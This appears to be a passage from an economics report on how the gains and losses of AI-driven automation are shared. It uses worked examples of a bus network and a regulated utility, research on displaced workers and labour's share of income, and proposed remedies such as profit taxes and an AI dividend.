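Later generations of women were no less likely to have a job, because growth in office and service work, some of it in occupations that had barely existed before, made up for the lost positions. But women who were already telephone operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with working women of the same age, family situation and neighbourhood. The former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

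The replacement of telephone operators with automatic switches is a close analogy in that a regulated monopoly was removing a whole occupation. It is less close in that the switches did only one job, while AI can now also do the clerical work that absorbed the next generation of workers.

### How much Dutch workers lost

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) followed workers at Dutch firms that made an unusually large investment in automation. Workers became more likely to leave and spent fewer days employed. Their lost earnings over five years averaged 10% of one year's earnings in the paper's 2020 draft and 8% in its 2019 draft. Wage rates hardly changed, and state benefits made up only part of the loss. Older workers, people in smaller firms and people with a mid-level education lost more.

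The average loss covers everyone who was at the firm beforehand, including people who stayed and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, each would have lost between 80% and 100% of a year's pay.

Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. AI could resemble either kind of investment. A tool that finds documents for a planner is like a new computer, while a system that answers the phone by itself is more like the machines that put Dutch workers out of a job.

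### AI and jobs in 2025 and 2026

The clearest signs of harm from AI so far are among young people looking for a first job. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a firm's whole staff. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The end of the technology hiring boom may explain some of the difference.

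In Danish data through 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations exposed to AI, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. A 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives also found little effect so far, but the executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. All this evidence predates the AI systems of late 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

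If firms cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer beginners, a count of redundancies will miss most of the people affected. An employer that leaves 100 posts unfilled as people retire displaces no workers, but 100 other people never get those jobs. They lose the difference between what those jobs would have paid and what they earn instead. That loss was apparently small for the generation that started work after telephone operators' jobs were automated.

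### Passengers' gain beside drivers' loss

The £20 million bus network illustrates both accounts. Automation cut its driver costs by £6 million a year, for a net saving of £3.5 million a year. If each driver costs £40,000 a year to employ, of which £34,000 is pay, 150 of the 250 drivers lose their jobs. As before, the operator keeps the saving for the four years left on its contract, and the authority then uses all of it to cut fares.

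Suppose 30 of the 150 drivers were about to retire and lose nothing. Another 90 spend six months out of work and then earn £4,000 a year less, which costs each of them £55,000 over ten years. The last 30 never find another job and lose six years' pay, or £204,000 each. Together the drivers lose £11.1 million before redundancy pay. The operator pays the 120 who lose income £10,000 each in redundancy. The table leaves out state benefits, the cost of conversion and discounting.

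| £ million | Years 1 to 4 | Years 5 to 10 | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Operator, before tax | +12.8 | 0 | +12.8 |
| Displaced drivers | −5.7 | −4.2 | −9.9 |

The drivers suffer more than half of their loss before fares fall. If 40,000 regular passengers share the benefit, each saves £87.50 a year from the fifth year. Even after redundancy pay, a driver who never works again loses about as much as 370 of those passengers combined gain over the ten years.

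The drivers' loss is much less certain than the fare cut. Over the first five years, before redundancy pay, it averages £33,000 for each of the 250 original drivers, or nearly a year's pay. That is about ten times the Dutch average of 10% of a year's pay, because this network removes most of its drivers at once. At the Dutch rate, the total five-year loss would be £850,000 instead of £8.3 million. Automating gradually, as drivers leave by choice, would bring the loss closer to the lower figure but delay the saving.

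### Is a driver's pound worth the same as a passenger's?

The last column sums to a net gain of £23.9 million. The arithmetic is correct, but this total gives the same weight to a pound saved on bus fares as to a pound of drivers' lost wages, which is a value judgement that facts about buses cannot establish.

There are reasonable arguments for counting a pound the same whoever gains or loses it. This keeps analysts' own sympathies out of the figures, and a government can help the losers through taxes and benefits. If it approves many such projects, most people may gain from more of them than they lose from. But this defence depends on the government providing that help, and a 58-year-old driver has little time to benefit from later projects.

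Most people think an extra pound matters more to someone who has less. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects lets officials weight gains and losses accordingly. Under its usual formula, £1 to a person on half the average income counts as about £2.46. If the displaced drivers had half the average income and the passengers had average incomes, the drivers' £9.9 million loss would count as £24.3 million, more than the passengers' gain. With the operator's profit included unweighted, the project's total gains would still exceed its losses. Many bus passengers are also poor, which would increase the weight on their gains.

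The £4,000 a year that re-employed drivers lose may have been an economic rent, paid out of the higher fares that an operator protected from competition could charge. Some people would say passengers are only getting their money back. Others would answer that the drivers took out mortgages on the strength of those wages and broke no rule by accepting them. This disagreement doesn't affect the calculation, which counts a pound equally whoever receives it, so a transfer from drivers to passengers leaves the total unchanged.

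Actually compensating the drivers would avoid some of these judgements. Paying them the full £11.1 million would take 32% of the £35 million saved over ten years. A 14% share, which is what Pacific employers put into their fund, would cover less than half of it. The operator saves £14 million before its contract ends, or £6 million after paying the £8 million conversion cost from the earlier example. If it gave all £6 million to the drivers, it would have no reason to convert, and the authority would still have to find another £5 million, which would delay passengers' cheaper fares by almost a year and a half.

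## Testing the claim that AI benefits will be broadly shared

On the bus network in the last section, 40,000 regular passengers gained, while 120 drivers lost income, some of them nearly £200,000 even after redundancy pay. One person could call that a broadly shared benefit and another could call it the opposite, because the phrase covers three different claims:

- **Prices will fall.** Fares did fall on the bus network, but only from the fifth year.
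- **Most people will be better off.** By head count they were, since the passengers outnumbered the losing drivers by more than 300 to one. But this doesn't follow from lower prices, because pay can fall further than prices do.
- **Gains will be evenly spread.** They weren't. Each passenger saved £87.50 a year, and a few drivers lost most of their remaining earnings.

### What companies and officials say

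In *AI Is an Economic Engine Propelling Productivity and Wages Up* (2025), CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, writes of AI's cost savings that "in competitive markets, those savings show up as lower prices and better service". It also expects higher pay, and points out that real hourly compensation in America rose by 61.9% between early 1973 and mid-2025. That works out to 0.9% a year. The figure is an average, which executives' pay can pull up while most people's stands still, so it is weak evidence that most people gained.

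OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", a promise that everyone will gain something, but no particular amount. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in June 2025 that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity", which is a claim about the price of AI itself. In 2021 he warned that without changes in public policy, "most people will end up worse off than they are today".

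*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as expecting the loss of jobs to be "unusually painful". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, calls it "unclear" whether AI will reduce or increase inequality. He thinks competition among AI companies would help to spread the gains but would not be enough by itself. Neither Amodei nor Barr promises that the gains will be even.

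### How little innovators usually keep

The best evidence for the claim that AI's benefits will be broadly shared comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

Nordhaus assumed that an innovation lowers costs, that the innovator at first keeps part of the saving as extra profit, and that rivals then copy the idea and compete the profit away. He used national data on profits and productivity to estimate the part kept. If innovators had kept much of it, profits should have risen noticeably when productivity grew, and they hardly did. His estimate was that innovators initially kept about 7% of the saving, and he judged that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year. If the saving itself lasts for ever,

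innovator's share = initial share × r / (r + d)

Here r is the discount rate and d is the yearly rate at which the profit shrinks. A discount rate of 9% reproduces his result: 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29 = 2.2%. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again concluded that consumers received most of the benefit.

Nordhaus's two inputs, the innovator's initial share of the saving and the rate d at which that share erodes, both depend on competition, and a regulated network has no rival to copy it. An American utility whose next rate case is three years away keeps the whole saving until then, compared with Nordhaus's initial share of 7%. At the same 9% discount rate, the utility captures 1 − 1.09^−3, or 23%, of the value of a permanent saving, about ten times Nordhaus's average. The owner of a scarce taxi licence may keep everything,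 because the initial share is 100% and d is zero.

A low average can easily hide such cases. If 5% of all gains arose in industries where firms kept 23%, and firms elsewhere kept 1.1%, the average would still be 2.2%. Nordhaus also measured only what producers kept, so his result leaves out what displaced workers lost. It is strong evidence that competition eventually lowers prices and weaker evidence that most people gain, but it is no evidence that the gains are spread evenly.

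### Have firms started to keep more?

Sceptics reply that competition has weakened. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of the increase. James Traina found that much of it disappears if marketing and management count as variable costs.

A firm with a 61% markup can still pass its savings on to customers. If it always charges 61% above marginal cost, it will cut its price by £16.10 when that cost falls by £10. Customers lose out when the markup rises as costs fall, which happens when a regulated price stays fixed while AI replaces staff.

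### When every firm automates at once

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that automation can hurt owners as well as workers. In their model, the firms in an industry sell to customers who include the industry's own workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in pay, but the worker then spends less, and the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry.

Let s be the saving per automated task, N the number of firms and ℓ the spending that the industry loses per task. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly that cost climbs. A firm acting alone automates a fraction

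(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its work, while firms that could agree on what was best for their joint profit would choose

(s − ℓ) / k

In one of the paper's illustrations, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, so the firm saves 70p for each £1 of pay. Displaced workers recover only 30% of their lost pay. They would have spent half of the missing 70p in the industry, so the industry loses 35p of sales. With seven firms, the one that automates loses 5p of those sales and its rivals lose 30p. The table sets k, the integration-cost parameter, at 1, so automating everything would add integration costs equal to half the original wage bill.

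| Number of firms | Work automated | Fall in workers' income | Owners' gain, as a share of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 24.5% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 36.8% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65.0% | 45.5% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70.0% | 49.0% | 0 |

More competition makes both firms and workers worse off in this model, the reverse of what Nordhaus's figures suggest. But the firms sell as much as before, so weaker demand lowers the price. The model counts the revenue firms lose as a result but not what buyers gain from paying less. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point about AI that raises output.) The loss to society is therefore smaller than the loss to firms and workers. Most people can still lose when prices fall, because workers' income falls by a larger percentage than the price.

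The size of the problem depends on several assumptions:

- **Displaced workers recover little of their pay.** This matters most. If they recovered 80%, close to what the drivers in the bus example recover over ten years, a very competitive industry would automate 70% of its work when 60% would be best for joint profit. If they recovered all of it, the gap would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.
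- **Owners spend none of their profits in the industry.** If they spent half, seven firms would automate 61% instead of 65%, still far above 35%.
- **Wages stay the same.** If displaced workers push wages down, automation saves less and the gap narrows. It closes only if wages fall so far that firms stop automating.
- **AI only cuts costs.** If it also raises output, each firm automates more in order to take sales from the others, and the gap widens.

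A monopoly gas network would behave like one firm among very many, although the first row of the table might suggest that it would hold back from automating. Its staff spend very little of their pay on gas distribution, so when it cuts jobs, nearly all the lost spending would have gone to shops, landlords and other businesses.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the effect would require more displacement than has happened so far. Its clearest sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, but American profits have recently risen.

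### Labour's falling share of income

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The 1929 figure was 49.5%, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025).

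A second official measure of labor's share covers only businesses outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* shows that this share was the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Most of the fall in labour's share happened before firms could have used generative AI. On the business measure, the share averaged 61.7% in the 1990s (S&P Global, 2026) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The latest figure is only about a point below that range. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline.

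ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects that the statistics count the rent homeowners would receive if they let their own homes. Between early 2015 and early 2026, rental income rose by 92% and wages and salaries by 68%, which lowers labour's share without any employer keeping more. This is a fair criticism of the 49.6% figure, but it doesn't explain the 52.8% figure, because the business measure leaves out owner-occupied housing.

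Labour's share can also fall while workers get richer. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If real hourly pay had risen by 1% that year, labour's share would have fallen from 52.8% to 52.2% even though workers were better off. The share is therefore evidence of how evenly income is spread, but gives little indication of whether most people gained.

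Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing similar firms that did and didn't adopt it. In the industry comparison described earlier, labour's share fell faster where firms used AI most, but that comparison could not show that AI was the cause.

### Where the firm's share goes

A firm that keeps the savings from automation still pays tax on them. If automation earns a British company an extra £100 in profit, the company pays £25 of it in corporation tax, which benefits the public if the government spends it well or lowers other taxes.

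The other £75 belongs to shareholders. At the end of 2022, overseas investors owned about 58% of the shares in Britain's quoted companies, British individuals about 11% and British pension funds under 2% directly, according to the Office for National Statistics. For a company with that mix of owners, £43 goes abroad, £8 to British individuals and about £1 to pension funds. Most of the rest goes to British investment funds and insurers, which also manage some pensions.

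Regulated companies often have different kinds of owners, so an analyst should check who owns each one. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, for example, bought a stake in the gas distributor SGN in 2005. If a pension scheme promises a fixed pension, extra profit may reduce the employer's contributions instead of raising what retired teachers receive, so ownership by a pension fund may not spread the gains as broadly as it suggests.

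Public ownership can give taxpayers most of the savings even when customers get none. Hong Kong's government owns about three-quarters of the railway operator MTR, whose fare formula does not pass labour savings on to passengers. If those savings added HK$100 to MTR's profit, the government would collect HK$16.50 in tax and own HK$62.60 of the remainder, for a total of about 79% of the saving.

Private wealth is much more concentrated. Barr reports that the richest tenth of American households hold 59% of wealth and the poorest half hold less than 3%. If $100 went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorest half would get less than $3 in total. Their actual share would probably be lower, since poorer households hold most of their wealth in homes and cars.

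Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, built a model in which the effect of automation on total consumption depends partly on ownership. Households in the model receive only part of the profit from automation, and the rest goes to owners outside the household sector. Consumption falls when ownership is concentrated, retraining is poor and old equipment loses its value quickly, but rises when ownership is broader and productivity gains are larger.

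Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases, but the pessimistic case is a stress test rather than a forecast. At the level of automation in that case, equipment wears out or becomes obsolete at about 18.5% a year, three times the model's normal rate.

### Five questions for any such claim

A claim about sharing becomes testable once its author has answered five questions. The table puts them to CCIA and to Altman.

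| Question | CCIA: savings become lower prices | Altman: AI will cost little more than electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Which service? | Any that uses AI | AI itself |
| Which pricing rule? | Free prices in a competitive market | AI suppliers' own prices |
| Whose saving? | The firm that uses AI | The AI supplier |
| By when? | No date | "Eventually" |
| Compared with what? | Not stated | Today's cost of AI |

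CCIA's claim depends on there being competition, so it doesn't cover the customers of a gas network, which has no competitors. Competition doesn't guarantee lower prices either. French restaurants had thousands of competitors but still passed on little of their tax cut. CCIA also doesn't say whether "lower prices" means lower than today or lower than they would have been without AI. The second reading is reasonable, but it would count a bus fare that rises by 2% instead of 3%, which most passengers wouldn't consider a lower price.

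Altman's prediction could come true without lowering anyone's utility bill. In the call-centre example, the AI supplier charged £300,000 a year and the utility's net saving was £364,000. If the AI cost nothing, the saving would rise to £664,000, and the utility would keep all of it until the regulator reset its price.

Timing also matters, because building AI may raise prices before using it lowers them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman* that Goldman Sachs estimates AI has added about 0.3 percentage points to one measure of annual US inflation by making electronics, software and electricity more expensive.

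A testable version of the claim might be that by April 2031, AI will have lowered gas distribution charges by 3% compared with what the regulator would otherwise have allowed. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, which makes it more useful than a promise to benefit everyone.

### Which remedy does what?

The American utility example, now in pounds, has a lasting saving of £10 million a year, a price reset after three years and a 7% discount rate. The table compares its split of the saving with the split under three other rules.

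| £ million, present value | Firm | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after three years | 26.2 | 116.6 | 0 |
| Reset after two years | 18.1 | 124.8 | 0 |
| Reset after three years, half the saving shared meanwhile | 13.1 | 129.7 | 0 |
| Reset after three years, 25% tax on the extra profit | 19.7 | 116.6 | 6.6 |

Sharing looks best for customers only when the firm doesn't have to pay for the change. If the firm had to spend £15 million installing the system and couldn't recover that from customers, it would lose money under the sharing rule and wouldn't install it, so customers would get nothing. With a two-year reset, the firm would still make £3.1 million. A regulator could also share only the savings left after the installation cost, but it would have to check that cost.

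A tax on profit is safer in this respect. If the firm can deduct the £15 million, it still makes £8.4 million after tax, because taking a quarter of a profit never turns it into a loss. But the money goes to taxpayers, and customers wait as long as before.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas criticize profit taxes for leaving the amount of automation unchanged. They prefer a tax on each automated task, which in the seven-firm example would be 30p for each £1 of pay replaced. That tax makes sense if firms are automating too much, but not if the only worry is that a network keeps too much of a worthwhile saving, because it would discourage the saving itself.

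Open tendering can recover nearly the whole saving when a contract ends, as on the bus network, if a second bidder has similar technology. Unlike sharing, tendering doesn't require the authority to measure the saving, but it is hard to use for gas pipes.

These remedies all affect prices, profits or tax revenue, but none replaces a displaced worker's pay. In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a brief for the campaign group Economic Security Project, Chao (2026) suggests improving unemployment insurance and creating an income floor for people who lose their jobs to AI. Better benefits would help only those who claim them, and in 2022 just 26% of unemployed Americans had applied for unemployment insurance since leaving their last job.

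Chao also discusses an "AI dividend" modelled on Alaska's state fund, which invests oil and gas royalties and pays residents a share of the returns. Every resident gets the same amount, so this proposal comes closest to an even spread. Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Paying every American that much would cost about $340 billion a year, five times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter. For now, most of the money would have to come from sources other than AI companies' profits.
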